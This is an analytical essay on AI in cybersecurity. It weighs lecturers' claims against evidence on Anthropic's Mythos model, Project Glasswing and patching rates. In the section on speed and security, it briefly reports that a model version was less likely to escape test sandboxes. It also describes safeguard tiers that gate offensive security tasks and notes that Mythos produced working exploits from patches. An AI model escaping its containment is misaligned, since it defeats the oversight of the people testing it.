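Ghernaouti doubts that companies worried about these weaknesses would solve much by buying more AI to defend themselves. Security teams can use AI to sort alerts, search code for flaws or investigate suspicious logins. But Al Mohaize reports Ghernaouti's view that people were not good at cybersecurity before AI and still aren't with it.

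### Who pays, and who runs the tools

Part of Ghernaouti's complaint is that customers have to add their own protection to AI products, which feeds the cybersecurity market. The existence of that market is weak evidence that the products are badly made, since people also buy locks for well-built houses. She would need to show that makers could prevent the flaws for less than customers spend guarding against them. That is plausible, because a maker can fix a flaw once, while thousands of customers would each have to work around it, but she gives no figures.

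Her argument about skills is better developed. Companies hoped AI would make up for a shortage of security specialists, she says, but they also lack people who can steer and control the AI, so the original problem remains. Her two examples of this work are stopping AI agents from spreading a compromise when they interact, and deciding which agents may access which others when the right answer depends on the context.

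Recent Swiss evidence mostly supports her. In a survey by the network and security company Cisco, which included about 200 Swiss managers and specialists, 51% complained that newcomers lacked practical experience with AI agents, and 39% that they lacked skills such as critical thinking. ICTjournal's *La relève suisse en cybersécurité manque de compétences en IA* (2026) also gives Cisco's figures for job adverts, which rose by 65% for senior posts and 5.9% for junior ones between October 2025 and March 2026. Cisco attributes this partly to AI now doing many routine tasks. AI therefore replaces some security work, which Ghernaouti plays down, but it increases demand for experienced people, who were already scarce. If employers hire few beginners, that shortage could get worse.

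### Speed, intelligence and security

Ghernaouti also argues that a system cannot be fast, intelligent and secure all at once. A fast and secure system, for example, has limited AI capabilities. She says this is because security always needs limits, whereas AI removes them.

She asserts this more than she argues for it. As a strict rule it is probably wrong, because a better design can improve several things at once. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it reported that the model had improved at finding software flaws and was less likely to escape from sandboxes, the closed environments used for testing (Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

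A weaker version of the claim, that making a given system more secure usually reduces its speed or capability, holds up well. Anthropic offers vetted security professionals its models with fewer safeguards, in three tiers. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 cybersecurity tasks. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks in the tier for purely defensive work and none in the tier for authorised mock attacks, where the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. Unvetted users could not get past the first prompt on any task.

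The safeguards limit what the model can do, as Ghernaouti would expect. But Anthropic can apply different limits to different people, so a hospital's security team can use abilities that a stranger can't. Vetting the team takes time and risks approving the wrong people.

### Her objection to "resilience"

At the end of her 2026 lecture, Ghernaouti commented on questions from the AI summit in New Delhi. One was which resilience strategies could reduce the risks of agentic AI while preserving innovation. She disliked the word "resilience" because it implies that security has already failed and people must now survive the consequences. She also thought the question took further innovation for granted without considering what AI is for. She objects to demands for trust on similar grounds. When a listener asked in 2023 whether people could trust AI to check data quality, she said it would depend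 on whether suppliers accepted responsibility for their products.

Her point about trust is reasonable, since a supplier that has to pay for failures has a stronger motive to prevent them. Her point about resilience is weaker, because no defence stops every attack and a hospital needs backups however much it spends on prevention. In her own textbook, she recommends spare capacity and duplicate equipment, which are resilience measures, and in 2023, according to Veron, she wanted suppliers to answer for the resilience of their products. Her case would be stronger if organisations were cutting prevention to pay for recovery, but she offers no evidence that they are.

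### Goldstein's race for speed

Guy-Philippe Goldstein, who teaches at the École de guerre économique in Paris, gave the next lecture in the series, on 16 March 2026. He was at least as worried as Ghernaouti about attackers, but thought defenders could win if they adopted AI quickly enough. Al Mohaize (2026) summarises his argument in *Cyber et AI à l’horizon 2030*.

Goldstein said that defenders had the advantage in a medieval siege, because they knew their fortress and could see the enemy coming, but that attackers have it in a large company. He cited figures from Palo Alto Networks and Google showing that attackers take about two days on average to get from the first break-in to stealing data, while defenders take five to ten days to notice. The data have typically been gone for three to eight days before anyone reacts, and that gap widens if AI speeds up only the attackers.

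He also showed a graph of how soon attackers exploit flaws listed in the CVE catalogue, the public register that gives each known software flaw a number. The share exploited on or before the day of publication rose from 39% in 2023 to 67% in early 2026. Because generative AI and agents spread over the same period, Al Mohaize concluded that AI contributes to the exploitation.

Al Mohaize names no source for the graph. The source may well be the Zero Day Clock, a website that gives very similar figures, 42% for 2023 and 68% for 2026. Sergej Epp of the security company Sysdig created the website, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zero Day Clock visualizes and quantifies the effects of AI*. Its figures cover only flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so they do not mean that attackers exploit two thirds of all new flaws.

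If this is the source, the 2026 figure rests on only 44 flaws, and counting so early probably inflates it. Suppose attackers will eventually exploit 100 of the flaws published in the first weeks of the year, 30 of them by publication day. If they have exploited only 14 of the other 70 by the time of the count, the share exploited by publication day is 30/44, or 68%, although it will end up at 30%. The rise also began before generative AI was widely available, since the site's figure went from 19% in 2018 to 34% in 2022.

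The security company VulnCheck counts flaws by when it first sees evidence of exploitation, which avoids most of this problem. In its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, the share of these flaws exploited on or before publication day fell from 28.93% in 2025 to 23.43% in the first half of 2026. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80. Attackers seem to be getting faster, but the 67% figure is not a reliable measure of how much.

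Goldstein's figures for defence also need care. He said that AI agents make detection 20 times faster, cut the average time to deal with an incident by 60%, and can investigate suspicious account use in three minutes, compared with a day at present. Four of his five sources, Stellar Cyber, Torq, ReliaQuest and Prophet Security, sell such systems. He also gave a more concrete example from Google, whose Big Sleep system had found about 25 critical flaws in 12 months and whose CodeMender system had repaired more than 60 since October.

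He recommends that organisations learn how fast attacks now move, build their own knowledge of AI and security, and slow intruders down by setting traps and dividing the network into smaller segments. They could also build a digital copy of the organisation to study attacks and mislead attackers. He thinks rules for the use of agents will probably be ineffective, so defenders should concentrate on technical protection. In reply to a listener's question, he conceded that small firms would struggle and that attackers could use them to reach larger ones.

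Ghernaouti's argument about skills applies to this programme too, because somebody has to run the traps and the digital copies. But she compares AI defence with good security, and Goldstein's argument shows that companies under attack have to compare it with the defence they would otherwise have.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Three weeks after Goldstein's lecture, Anthropic announced a much stronger example of AI defence. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of these discoveries. The first flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. The second was 16 years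 old and was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The third was a chain of flaws in Linux that gave an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

Anthropic thought the model too dangerous for general release and gave it to defenders first through Project Glasswing. Launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source groups. In June, it extended access to about 150 more organisations, as announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

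David Lindner, head of security at the software company Contrast Security, was unimpressed by Anthropic's Mythos model. "We’ve never had a problem finding vulnerabilities," he told Fortune, adding that his profession left many of them unfixed. Anthropic itself said that over 99% of the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched. Lindner also pointed out that the model does little against criminals who impersonate an employee's boss (Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*).

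The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to judge it (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the similar argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of cybersecurity tests. If so, Anthropic's marketing is open to criticism, but AI defence is more important, because several companies can already build such a model.

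### How patching stands now

The 99% figure was partly due to developers having had little time to respond. Seven months later, the number of patches is still small. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The count on 2 November was as follows.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
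| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, or 1.7% of everything the models had found. Of the reports, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without an outside check. Only 1,862 came from the checked group, so more than 4,000 confirmed findings had apparently not reached maintainers. Anthropic says human review limits the pace.

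VulnCheck, which has followed the project critically since April, finds even fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, just 15 more than in September, along with more than 1,600 duplicates (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). The ledger omits many details until a disclosure deadline passes, which may explain why its total is lower than Anthropic's.

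Some of the reports are also poor. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34, confirmed six as minor, and have yet to assess nine. Anthropic has begun sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who ask for them, and offers a scanner for sorting findings themselves. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, quotes Garrity's complaint that this shifts the burden onto the volunteers Glasswing promised to help.

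Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox after testing it with Mythos. Business customers used another Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. According to the May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), these firms do better because they control their code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. The Hacker News reported that Glasswing's partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July, but that total doesn't show how many they fixed.

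A patch protects only those who install it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that companies often have to test an update and shut systems down to apply it, and that most attacks use known flaws the victim hasn't patched. Publishing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Mythos built working attacks from eight of the 18 Firefox security patches it was given. Its attacks on Windows cost about $2,000 each. A wave of patches could therefore raise the risk for organisations that are slow to update, even as it protects the rest.

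Ghernaouti is right that AI has not removed the need for skilled people. The figures also fit her remark that innovation often moves problems instead of solving them, since the shortage has moved from people who can find flaws to people who can check and repair them. AI could write more of the repairs, but its patches can introduce new flaws, so they need checking too.

Her broader claim, that people are still no good at cybersecurity even with AI, is less well supported. Firefox is safer than it was, and the same method works for any company with the staff to use it. Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws that VulnCheck traces to Anthropic. That could mean that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers could use them, or that most of the flaws were of little use to criminals. Even Garrity, a persistent critic of Glasswing, said in July that the evidence so far suggested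 the strongest models were more likely to help defenders than attackers.

### Suppliers, local software and essential uses

Ghernaouti gave most of her remedies in answers to listeners in 2023. She wants AI suppliers to take responsibility for the quality and reliability of their products. At present, users and companies carry the risk. Making suppliers responsible would answer her question about who pays. Campus Cyber's *Mythos et autres modèles-frontière* (2026), a paper from a French cybersecurity association, reports that many specialists also want to hold software makers more accountable for flaws, building on the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

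She does not explain how responsibility would work for open-source software, which she also recommends. If the volunteers behind a free program had to pay for the damage its flaws caused, many would probably stop working on it. If the law exempted them, somebody else would have to be responsible for the flaws, perhaps the companies that build the program into their products.

She favours keeping data local and, for organisations with the skills to maintain them, using open-source models. She cited the theft of genetic data from 23andMe as an example of the danger of handing data to a distant company. She also wants schools and universities to teach open source, and thinks public support should go to local developers before large, established companies.

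Campus Cyber shares her concern about dependence but describes a difficult choice for European companies, which already get over 70% of their security products from outside Europe. They must either buy American AI to get the best protection or face AI-equipped attackers "à mains nues" (with bare hands). The association wants companies to develop AI defences as quickly as possible, using European or open-source models under human supervision. This is close to what Ghernaouti recommends, except that Campus Cyber treats AI defence as urgent. According to Axios, some open-source models could find flaws about as well as Mythos by June. That makes running models locally more realistic for companies with the staff to do it, although attackers can download the same models.

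Her third remedy is to rank the uses of digital technology and put essential ones first, especially in a crisis. She thinks many applications serve entertainment more than need, and that cutting back would also save energy. She admits this would be painful and require a strategy and political will. She calls the general principle "retenue numérique" (digital restraint), which means limiting technology to uses that justify their risks and costs. She contrasts it with a headlong rush into more technology.

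Restraint can reduce risk, since a company that never connects an AI agent to its payment system can't lose money through that agent. In the usual risk formula, this lowers the company's vulnerability, and keeping less data also lowers its possible losses. Neither reduces the threat. The company still runs an operating system and a browser, and an attacker with a strong model can look for flaws in both. So although restraint is a good reason to turn down a chatbot that nobody needs, it is a poor reason to turn down a tool that finds flaws in software the company can't do without.

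### A regulator that would not work for now

In 2026, a listener asked Ghernaouti whether AI needs a regulatory authority. She said yes, but that it would not work for now, and that AI suppliers proclaim themselves the regulators. She also has doubts about law in general. She thinks data-protection law can't withstand pressure from markets and innovation, and cites the EU's current reform of its data-protection rules, which may weaken them. She also thinks international cooperation is very difficult at present.

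This fits poorly with her first remedy. Suppliers are unlikely to accept costly responsibilities voluntarily, so legislators or regulators would probably have to impose them. She does not say what would have to change for a regulator to be effective. Public pressure is one possible answer. In 2023 she favoured more power for consumer associations and compared resistance to an all-digital society with resistance to chemicals. She also suggested that people might rethink their need for digital technology once its drawbacks became unbearable, but thought that point had not yet come.

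### The objection from medicine

Another listener in 2023 asked whether the step backwards she recommended would also set back science, particularly medicine. Ghernaouti replied that she wanted a "reasoned and reasonable" use of digital technology, not a return to the past. She said society could keep scientific progress by building systems that respect people's rights and by prioritising essential work over resource-intensive entertainment.

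The reply answers the charge that she is against technology. Her test would presumably allow a hospital to use AI to read scans but rule out an app that generates joke videos. Most cases are harder. Mythos, for example, is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its skill at finding flaws to its general abilities in programming and reasoning. If a government held back such models because people mostly used them for trivial things, it would hold back the hospital's defences too. She could respond by proposing restrictions on uses but not on research, but she doesn't discuss the difference.

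In 2023 she said that suppliers and technology giants should not draw the line, and nor should politicians who may not fully understand the problem, but she did not propose a body that should. She regretted the lack of public debate and of any coherent plan, but offered no test for what counts as essential and no estimate of what restraint would cost.
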